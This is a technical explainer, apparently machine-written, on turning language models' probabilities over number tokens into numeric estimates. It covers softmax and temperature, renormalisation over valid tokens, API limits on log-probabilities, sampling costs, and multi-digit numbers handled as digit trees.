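# Reading numeric estimates from language models' probabilities over number tokens

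## How a language model assigns probabilities to numbers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Before writing each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. People often ask such models for a number, such as a grade for an essay, the chance that a bill will pass, or a percentage for the model's confidence in its last answer. The stated number is the one that appears in the reply. The number distribution consists of the probabilities the model assigned to each number it could have written. Two replies with the same stated number can have very different number distributions.

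Researchers with access to these probabilities combine them into an estimate, most often a mean, and use it instead of the number the model writes. Grossman and Chen (2026) used this method to rate the difficulty of texts in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, and Thelwall and Yang (2025) used it to score 96,800 journal articles for research quality in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. The method relies on the same steps a model uses to write any word.

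### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. A single digit is one token, but longer numbers may take several, depending on which groups of digits are in the vocabulary.

For every token in the vocabulary, the network produces a score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

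$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.3, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.6, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

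Programming interfaces that expose token probabilities usually return them as log-probabilities, which are their natural logarithms. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative log-probabilities. Thelwall and Yang asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score an article on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment. At the point where the model wrote "3", the interface returned −0.0032 for "3", −5.75 for "2" and −9.88 for "4". Raising $e$ to each of these powers gives 99.7%, 0.3% and 0.005%. As *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, log-probabilities can also replace logits as input to the softmax, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

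Some models don't give users access to their log-probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read all its logits.

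### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A decoding method uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the textbook model would continue with "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to its probability, so the model would produce "all" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8% of the time. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position.

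Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and then applies the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values widen the gaps between logits. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Higher values flatten the distribution, and at 10 the four words all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a temperature range of 0 to 2.

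### A rating on a scale from 0 to 9

Suppose a prompt contains a paragraph and the question "How clearly written is this paragraph, from 0 (incomprehensible) to 9 (perfectly clear)? Reply with one digit." The probabilities in this table are invented and, for simplicity, sum to 1 across the ten digits. A real model usually assigns a little probability to other tokens, such as a space or the word "three".

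| Digit | Log-probability | Probability | Running total | Digit × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −3.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −2.41 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −2.04 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 5 | −1.83 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 6 | −1.90 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 7 | −1.27 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 1.96 |
| 8 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
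| 9 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The mode, the single most probable digit, is 7. Greedy decoding writes the mode, so 7 is the stated number. The median is 6, because the running total first reaches one half there. The expected value, or mean, is the sum of the last column:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, p_k = 5.46$$

The model's reply was 7, but it gave 7 a probability of only 0.28 and was more than five times as likely to write a lower digit (0.61) as a higher one (0.11). For a second paragraph, the model might give 0.02 to 6, 0.90 to 7 and 0.08 to 8. The stated number is again 7, and the mean is 7.06. The two paragraphs would tie for clarity if ranked by stated number, even though the second paragraph's mean is more than a point and a half higher. The standard deviation, which measures how far the digits typically lie from the mean, is 1.9 for the first paragraph and 0.3 for the second.

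*AIR* (2025), a study of the data that developers use to teach models human preferences, describes three ways to get a score on this same scale. The first takes the greedy answer, the second runs the model five times at a temperature of 1 and averages the digits, and the third weights each digit by its probability and adds the results. The five-run average estimates the same 5.46 as the weighted sum, but for the distribution in the table, random sampling would typically make it miss by about 0.85.

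Temperature also changes the mean. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 7 in the table rises from 0.28 to 0.48, and the mean rises from 5.46 to 6.01. At 2, the probability of 7 falls to 0.19 and the mean to 5.03. The mode stays at 7 because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A mean can therefore only be interpreted if the temperature is known, which is usually 1.

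### The probability of writing "70" and a written "70%"

A model's answer is easier to confuse with the probability of writing that answer when the requested number is itself a probability rather than a rating. For example, a model asked for the chance of rain tomorrow, in percent, might assign a probability of 0.35 to writing "70", 0.25 to "60", 0.20 to "80", 0.15 to "75" and 0.05 to "30". The 70% is a forecast of rain, while the 0.35 is how often the model would write "70" if asked the same question many times at a temperature of 1. If the model instead assigned a probability of 0.99 to writing "70", it would almost always give the same forecast, but that forecast would still leave a 30% chance of a dry day. The expected value of the five candidates, 68.25%, is also an estimate of the chance of rain.

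Both kinds of probability can stand side by side in one formula. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model write its confidence as a decimal, and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0.":

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

$P(d)$ is the probability of writing the digit $d$. The bracket is the midpoint of the confidence range that the digit stands for, so a 7 counts as 0.75. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) also separates the probability of writing digits from the confidence they stand for. In its example of a written "95%", the "9" and the "5" each have a distribution over alternatives.

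One can also measure a model's confidence without a written percentage, by asking "Will it rain tomorrow, yes or no?" and reading off the probability of the token "Yes". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the term token confidence for the probability that a model assigns to an answer, and verbalized confidence for the confidence it states in words or numbers.

Thelwall and Yang found that the percentages a model writes can differ widely from its token probabilities. In one set of requests, GPT-4o mini wrote a percentage for each of the four research scores. In another, it gave a single score, and they read the token probabilities. The most common written answer was 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for scores of 1 to 4. If those percentages predicted the model's own scoring, it would give a 3 in 40% of runs, but more than 90% of its scores for the same articles were 3. The token probabilities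 matched the spread of its actual scores closely, though not exactly. A close match is expected because the model generates its scores from those probabilities, and it doesn't show whether either set of figures is right about the articles.

### Numbers as categories

The softmax treats the tokens "7" and "8" as separate vocabulary entries, like "cat" and "Tuesday", without using their numeric values. Standard training does the same. At each position in a real text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong tokens.

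Suppose the correct digit is 7. One model gives 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8", while another gives 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "2". Both have a loss of 0.51, although their means are 7.4 and 5.0. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), a paper on training models to score images, gives a similar example in which the correct answer is 2 and the loss is the same for writing 1 as for writing 9.

In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) objected that language models treated numerals like other words, as categories from a fixed list. The models of that time replaced every numeral outside the list with a single "unknown" token and ignored the smoothness of quantities such as height or age. Spithourakis and Riedel built an alternative that computes each numeral's probability from a smooth curve over the number line. Current models can write any number using digits or groups of digits, so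 they no longer need the "unknown" token, but they are still trained with a loss that treats number tokens as categories. *DEL* (2026) lists GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the model families that use this loss. Penalties for numerical distance remain optional additions.

A model can still learn that 7 is close to 8, because its training text reflects the order of numbers. If products that some reviewers rate 7 often get an 8 from others and rarely a 2, the model's loss over many such reviews is lowest when its probabilities follow the same pattern. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property to use a model's distribution in place of the true one, because in theory the distribution that minimises cross-entropy is the true distribution of answers given the question. The theory assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent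 that distribution. The distribution is also of the answers people write, so if they prefer round numbers, a well-trained model should put more probability on 70 than on 69 or 71.

### Measures of error and calibration

Whether a number distribution gives better estimates than the stated number depends partly on the scoring method. In the definitions below, $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ is the estimate. Researchers average the errors over many questions.

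- Squared error is $(y-\hat{y})^2$. If human raters gave the first paragraph above a 4, the stated 7 has a squared error of 9 and the mean of 5.46 has one of 2.13.
- Absolute error is $\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert$, which is 3 and 1.46 in the same case. It gives large misses less weight. On clinical records with a few enormous values, Spithourakis and Riedel's smooth model had an average absolute error of 57 against 80 for the ordinary softmax, yet the two practically tied on the square root of the average squared error, at 999 and 998.
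- Rank correlation measures whether estimates put items in the same order as the true values, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's takes the pairs of items that both lists order the same way, subtracts the pairs that they order differently, and divides by the number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Thelwall and Yang chose Spearman's because GPT-4o mini used a narrower range of scores than the human experts, and rank correlation ignores such differences of scale.
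- The Brier score applies to forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. It is squared error with true values of 0 and 1, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, note.
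- Expected calibration error tests calibration, the agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. One sorts $N$ forecasts into bins of similar probability and computes $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\lvert f_b - c_b\rvert$, where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts with an average probability of $c_b$, and the event happened in a fraction $f_b$ of them. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day can score a perfect 0 without telling wet days from dry ones, so this measure needs another beside it.
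- Interval coverage is the share of questions for which the true value falls inside a range that the model's distribution marks out. In the table of ratings, the digits from 3 to 8 hold 91% of the probability. If ranges built to hold 91% contain the true rating for only 60% of paragraphs, the distributions are too narrow.

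## Reading a number that fits in one token

A number distribution is easiest to read when every number on the scale is a single token, because one set of token probabilities covers the whole scale. Ratings from 0 to 9 are single tokens in almost any model, and some vocabularies have a token for every number up to 999. If a model writes longer numbers digit by digit, reading their distribution takes the extra steps in the next section.

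### The procedure

1. Word the prompt so that the number comes next. Ask for the number alone and, if the software allows it, start the model's reply with fixed words such as "Rating:".
2. Run the model once and take the token probabilities at the position where the number belongs.
3. For each number, add the probabilities of all the tokens that encode it, such as "7" with and without a leading space.
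4. Discard all other tokens and divide the sums by their total, so that they add up to 1. This is renormalisation.
5. Compute the mean, the median or another summary.

In symbols, let $T_k$ be the set of tokens that encode the number $k$, and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$. Then

$$q_k=\sum_{t\in T_k}p_t,\qquad m=\sum_k q_k,\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_k k\,q_k$$

where $m$ is the total probability on numbers and $\hat\mu$ is the mean.

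Suppose a model rating a paragraph assigns probability 0.50 to "7", 0.10 to "7" with a leading space, 0.18 to "8", 0.02 to "8" with a leading space, 0.08 to "6" and 0.12 to "The". Adding the probabilities for each number gives 0.60 for 7, 0.20 for 8 and 0.08 for 6. These total $m$ = 0.88, so the mean is 6.28/0.88 = 7.14. Without dividing by $m$, the result would be 6.28, as if every reply starting with "The" were a rating of 0. A study described later, in which models rate themselves from 0 to 9, uses the same procedure.

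Researchers also use step 3 for words. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models for the colour of a marble drawn from a bag, and added the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space.

Spaces can also cause trouble in step 1. In many vocabularies, the token for a common word includes the space before it. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2, an older model, gave "one" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced that probability to 5 in 10 million. Other vocabularies have no token that joins a space to a digit, so a model may write the space first and the number one position later. Printing the most probable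 tokens for a few test prompts reveals both problems.

If the reply has no fixed format, the first step is to find the number in it. In their study of language-model judges, Wang, Zhang and Choi used the last position where score tokens held more than half of the probability. For models they ran themselves without reasoning, they avoided this search by starting the reply with words such as "Rating A:".

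### What the discarded probability can mean

The discarded share, $1-m$, covers replies that begin another way. The model may be about to refuse, write a preamble such as "Sure", or give the number in another format, such as "seven". Renormalisation assumes that these replies would have led to the same mix of ratings as the rest. That is plausible when only the format differs, but less so if the model tends to write "This is a difficult case" before a middling rating, and a refusal has no rating at all.

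Lovering and colleagues therefore report the total probability on valid answers alongside their results. As rules of thumb, they consider the distribution uninterpretable when the total is 0.30 and start to interpret it when the total is above about 0.75. The total varied with the model and the question. On the marble questions, eight models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) put between 0.30 and 0.54 on the two colours. When asked for a whole number from a stated interval, the same eight put between 0.82 and 0.96 on valid numbers. GPT-4o put 0.95 on valid numbers, but GPT-4o mini put only 0.68.

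A model's habitual opening can take up nearly all the probability at the first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, the most likely first token from Google's Gemma4-31B-it had an average probability of 0.995. When forced to start with other tokens, the model solved about as many problems, so the opening had little to do with the answer. A numeric estimate read at that position would use only the remaining 0.005.

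### First tokens and written answers

Most evidence on whether first tokens match written answers comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers compare the probabilities of the option letters (A, B, C). In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, ten times each with the options shuffled. They compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option the model chose in its written reply. The mismatch rate ranged from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3% for the largest.

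Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch. When a prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model had C as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A sample rating in a prompt could distort a number distribution in the same way. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers varied the prompt. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens agreed with its written answers, where both were about equally stable.

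*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems in newer models and tests a remedy. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, or it may be an option letter used as an ordinary word, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". A rating could be misread in the second way if a reply opened with the "1" of a numbered list.

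To fix this, they started the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so a fixed opening doesn't remove the need to check $m$.

The same experiments suggest that a low $m$ doesn't always make a reading worthless. Without the fixed opening, choosing the most probable of the four letters still gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 63.1% on MMLU, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the opening raised accuracy to 68.4% and reduced a variant of the expected calibration error from 0.206 to 0.129. The lower calibration error matters more for a mean, which depends on the whole distribution and not only on the top answer.

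In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting models to predict how people answered political surveys, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses. First-token methods gave more invalid answers than the others, especially with reasoning models, and were less stable when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest models scored 0.27 with plain first-token probabilities, 0.53 when the software allowed only valid options as the first token, and 0.74 when the model wrote its choice in a fixed format that also allowed only valid options.

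These results concern letters and names, where one wrong answer is no closer than another. With ratings, the error is small if the first-token reading is 7 and the full reply gives 8. The mismatch rates therefore don't apply directly to ratings, but the causes do. Comparing first-token readings with a sample of full replies is an easy way to check for mismatches.

### Missing alternatives

Most commercial interfaces return only the most probable tokens at each position, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes. This limits how precisely one can know the mean. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and the returned tokens are all numbers, with a total probability of 0.97 and a renormalised mean of 70. They contribute 0.97 × 70 = 67.9 to the full mean. The full mean could then be anywhere from 67.9, if the missing 0.03 is all on 0, to 70.9, if it is all on 100. If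 none of the missing tokens are numbers, the mean is 70, which is also within this 3-point range.

For a scale from $a$ to $b$, with probability $c$ on the returned number tokens and $u$ on everything the interface left out,

$$\text{width of the band}=\frac{u}{c+u}\,(b-a)$$

Neither $c$ nor $u$ includes returned tokens that are not numbers. If the interface returned a probability of 0.50 for "I" and 0.47 for numbers, the same missing 0.03 would give a band of 6 points.

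The band assumes a worst case that is often impossible, because no missing token can be more probable than the least probable returned token. If the least probable returned token has a probability of 0.0005, the missing 0.03 must be spread over at least 60 tokens. With one token per number, the 3-point band shrinks to about 1.5 points at most. The median is usually less sensitive to the missing probability. If the missing tokens are all numbers, the median lies between the numbers at which the running total of the returned probabilities reaches 0.47 and 0.50, and these are often the same number.

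Some software can restrict the model's vocabulary to the valid answers. Ahnert and colleagues did this so that no option would be missing. Applying the softmax to fewer tokens keeps the ratios between them, so the result equals the full-vocabulary distribution renormalised over the valid answers. However, the restriction hides $m$, so a rating from a model that would otherwise have refused looks like any other.

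### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

OpenAI's chat interface and its newer Responses interface, documented in *Create a model response*, both return log-probabilities on request. The chat interface returns at most 20 alternatives per position, and OpenAI warns that some responses contain fewer. Twenty alternatives can cover a scale from 0 to 9 even if each digit has two tokens, but they cover at most a fifth of a scale from 0 to 100.

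OpenAI does not allow log-probabilities during reasoning, so developers cannot get them from GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which cannot run without reasoning. Developers can request them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna after turning reasoning off.

Computing a mean requires the probabilities of alternative tokens as well as the one the model wrote, and an API may not return them even when its documentation says log-probabilities are supported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

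Hsiao reports that Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't return token probabilities, so the alternative for these models is sampling. Ahnert and colleagues use open-weight reasoning models and read the full probability distribution for the first token after the reasoning.

### Averaging sampled answers

Where an interface withholds log-probabilities, one can ask the same question $K$ times and average the answers. The standard error, the typical distance between this average and the mean of the model's distribution, is

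$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. To halve the error, one needs four times as many answers. For the first paragraph in the previous section's rating example, $\sigma$ is 1.9, so 25 answers give a standard error of 0.38 and 100 answers give 0.19.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the prompt has 500 tokens and each reply, including its reasoning, has 200, one answer costs 1.5 cents. Rating 1,000 paragraphs would then cost $15 with one answer each, or $375 with 25 answers each from separate requests. Using 100 answers per paragraph instead of 25 would halve the error and cost $1,500.

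In practice, one has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same answers, which fails when they are all identical. Twenty identical answers give an estimated error of zero, but at 95% confidence the model could still give other answers up to 14% of the time. A larger sample can also contain few distinct answers because the model's distribution is narrow. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports that Llama-3.3-70B named only two different airports when asked 300 times for a single destination for departures from Indianapolis, but 35 when asked once for a written distribution. An answer with a probability of 1% would appear at least once in 300 draws about 95% of the time, so more sampling would have added little.

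Replies without a number need a rule too, and the choice affects the average. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), which counts sampled answers to questions about values, divides each invalid reply equally among all the options. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead gave the lowest score, 1, when they found no valid score. If a tenth of the replies on their scale from 1 to 9 contain no number and the rest average 7, the overall average is 7 when the invalid replies are dropped, 6.8 when they are divided equally, and 6.4 when they are scored as 1. With 25 answers and a $\sigma$ of 1.9, the standard error is 0.38, which is smaller than the gap of 0.6 between the highest and lowest of these averages.

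## Reading a number that spans several tokens

If a model writes 38 as "3" and then "8", the probabilities at the first position cover only the first digit. The probabilities for the second digit depend on the first, and a single reply shows them only for the first digit the model wrote. Recovering the full distribution over numbers also requires the second-digit probabilities after each of the other possible first digits.

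### How tokenizers split numbers

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two common schemes for numbers. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports the second scheme for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tokenizers that use the second scheme cut longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and any leftover digits form a shorter last token (*Number Cookbook*, 2024).

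| Number | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 42 | 4, 2 | 42 |
| 385 | 3, 8, 5 | 385 |
| 1200 | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 120, 0 |
| 42235630 | 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0 | 422, 356, 30 |

Some older vocabularies followed neither scheme and had tokens for whichever digit strings were common in text. GPT-2 therefore had single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3 splitting 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630.

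Different versions of the same model family can split numbers into tokens differently. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini uses one more token for 10 than for 9, as do Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports that the later Phi-4 has a single token for every number up to 999. Li and Wagle used Qwen3.5, which is newer than Qwen2.5 but still splits numbers into digits.

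For closed models, one may have to infer how the tokenizer groups digits. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sent strings of 1 to 40 digits to Anthropic's token counter. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the count rose at the 1st digit and every third digit after it, which fits groups of three from the left. The counter returns only estimated totals, so it can't confirm where the tokenizer splits the string.

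With an open-weight model, one can run the tokenizer to see how it splits a number. Li and Wagle recommend tokenizing the prompt and the number together, because Llama 2's tokenizer adds an extra token to a number tokenized on its own.

Three-digit tokens make a number distribution easier to read, but they may make arithmetic harder to learn. *Number Cookbook* trained models of 0.9 billion parameters with each tokenization scheme, and one-digit tokens gave the highest accuracy on addition and multiplication.

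### The digit tree

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a digit sequence:

$$P(d_1 d_2 \dots d_n)=P(d_1)\,P(d_2\mid d_1)\cdots P(d_n\mid d_1\dots d_{n-1})$$

The possible digit sequences form a tree in which the first digit selects one of ten branches, each branch splits into ten more, and so on. Three positions with ten options each can therefore represent 1,000 values (Song and Bahri, 2025, *Decoding-based Regression*). The probabilities at each level of the tree form a histogram. For two-digit numbers, the first level gives the probability of the thirties, the forties and so on, and the second level divides each of those groups into single numbers.

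In this invented example, a model must answer with a two-digit number:

| First digit | Probability | Second digit | Resulting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | always 8 | 38 with 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 to 9, equally likely | 40 to 49 with 0.05 each |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 to 9, equally likely | 50 to 59 with 0.01 each |

The mode is 38, which is eight times as probable as any other number. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "4" first and then one of ten equally probable digits. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the mode only when each number is a single token. Song and Bahri suggest approximating the mode with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable beginnings at each step. Keeping two is enough here, because beam search then keeps "3" at the first step and finds 38 at the second.

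Lowering the temperature always makes the mode more probable when each number is a single token, but it can make the mode less probable when numbers span several tokens. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the first-digit probabilities from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02, so the probability of 38, the mode, falls slightly. If each number were a single token with its original probability, the same temperature would raise the probability of 38 to 0.86.

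A bias towards certain digits matters most at the first position. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, gave models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. "1" often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B produced, instead of 10%, and the model produced too few 8s and 9s. Moving a probability of 0.02 from "8" to "1" lowers the mean of a two-digit number by 1.4 at the first digit and by 0.14 at the second.

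### The prefix problem

The chain rule gives the probability that a reply begins with certain digits, but the number may continue after them. Suppose someone asks how many people will attend an event, and the probability that the model's answer begins with "12" is 0.30. After "12", the model stops with probability 0.4, adds "0" with probability 0.5, and adds "5" with probability 0.1. After "120", it stops with probability 0.8 and adds another "0" with probability 0.2. After "125" or "1200", it always stops.

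| Number | Calculation | Probability | Number × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 × 0.4 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 120 | 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.12 | 14.40 |
| 125 | 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.75 |
| 1200 | 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.03 | 36.00 |

If we treated 0.30 as the probability of the number 12, this part of the tree would add 3.6 to the mean. It should add 55.6, most of it from 1,200.

The solution is to multiply by the probability that the number ends:

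$$P(\text{exactly }12)=P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(\text{end}\mid 12)$$

Any token that can't continue a number can mark its end. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, put an end marker after every number in the prompt so that the model would do the same in its answer. Li and Wagle start the reply with "Best answer: [" and require a closing bracket, because "1]" can't be the beginning of "12]". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) counts a "2" as the number 2 only if the reply ends there, so that the probability of 20 isn't included in the probability of 2.

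Three-digit tokens don't remove the problem, since "120" can be the start of "1200". A model can also write 120 as "12" and then "0", even though its vocabulary has a token for 120. Strictly, the probability of a number is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens, as Vieira and colleagues show for text in general. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the possible splits and adds up their probabilities. The correction is often tiny. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, the usual tokens for "Hello, world" had a probability of 0.98, while a version that cut "Hello" in two had about 0.00002.

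### Renormalising in a tree

When each number is a single token, we discard the invalid tokens and divide each remaining probability by the sum of those that remain. In a tree of multi-token numbers, we can do this at every position or once at the end, and the results can differ.

Suppose the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 100, and the model gives "7" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each as the first digit. After "8" it always writes "5" and stops. After "7" it writes "5" and stops with probability 0.2, and writes a decimal point with probability 0.8, as if the scale ended at 10. The valid answers are therefore 75, with probability 0.1, and 85, with probability 0.5. If we divide these by their total at the end, 85 gets five sixths of the probability and the mean is 83.3. If we instead renormalise at each position, we exclude the decimal point after "7", so 75 gets the full 0.5 and the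 mean is 80.

Renormalising at each position matches blocking invalid tokens while the model writes, whereas renormalising at the end matches discarding invalid replies and asking again. Li and Wagle renormalise at the end when they read a model's answer. Requeima and colleagues block non-numeric tokens at each position when they compute probabilities, but discard invalid replies when they sample. A large difference between the means from the two methods is a sign that the model often leaves the required format partway through a number.

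### From digits to a density

For a continuous quantity such as a temperature, a digit string can stand for a range of values. If the model cuts off everything after one decimal place, "1.0" covers all values from 1.0 up to 1.1. Gruver and colleagues, who used language models to forecast time series, spread the probability of each string evenly over its range. The density is the probability divided by the width of the range. With $n$ decimal places, the width is $10^{-n}$, so a value $x$ in range $k$ has the density

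$$f(x)=10^n\,p_k,\qquad \log f(x)=\log p_k+n\log 10$$

Densities allow a fair comparison between answers with different numbers of digits. Suppose the true temperature is 12.34 degrees. One model gives a probability of 0.02 to "12.3", and another gives 0.0025 to "12.34". The second probability is smaller, but its density is higher, at 0.25 per degree compared with 0.20 for the first. If the software divided the temperatures by 100 before giving them to the model, dividing the density by 100 converts it back to the original units.

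The ranges are a convention, and a model that rounds to one decimal place would instead write "1.0" for values from 0.95 to 1.05, which shifts every range by half a step. Requeima and colleagues note that the probability of "12" with an end marker may not equal the probability the model gives to values from 12 to 13. They compared their densities with histograms of 1,000 sampled answers per question and judged the two visually similar.

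Extra digits don't always make a density more accurate. Song and Bahri studied models that learn a distribution from examples, using binary digits. Each extra digit halves the width of the ranges into which the model divides the possible values. This cuts the squared error from coarse ranges by about three quarters, but doubles the error from having few examples in each range. When they fitted a bell-shaped curve with 16,384 examples, about five binary digits, or 32 ranges, worked best.

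### The independent-digit shortcut

A commercial interface usually returns alternatives only along the path that the model wrote. If the reply is "89", it shows the probabilities of other first digits, and of other second digits after "8", but not of second digits after "9". Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore use a shortcut to estimate two-digit confidence percentages. It treats the digits as independent and adds their expected values:

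$$\hat\mu_{\text{shortcut}}=\sum_{a=0}^{9}10a\,P(a)+\sum_{b=0}^{9}b\,P(b\mid a^*)$$

Here $a$ is the tens digit, $b$ is the units digit and $a^*$ is the tens digit that the model wrote. The exact mean replaces the last sum with an average over all tens digits:

$$\mu=\sum_{a=0}^{9}P(a)\left(10a+\sum_{b=0}^{9}b\,P(b\mid a)\right)$$

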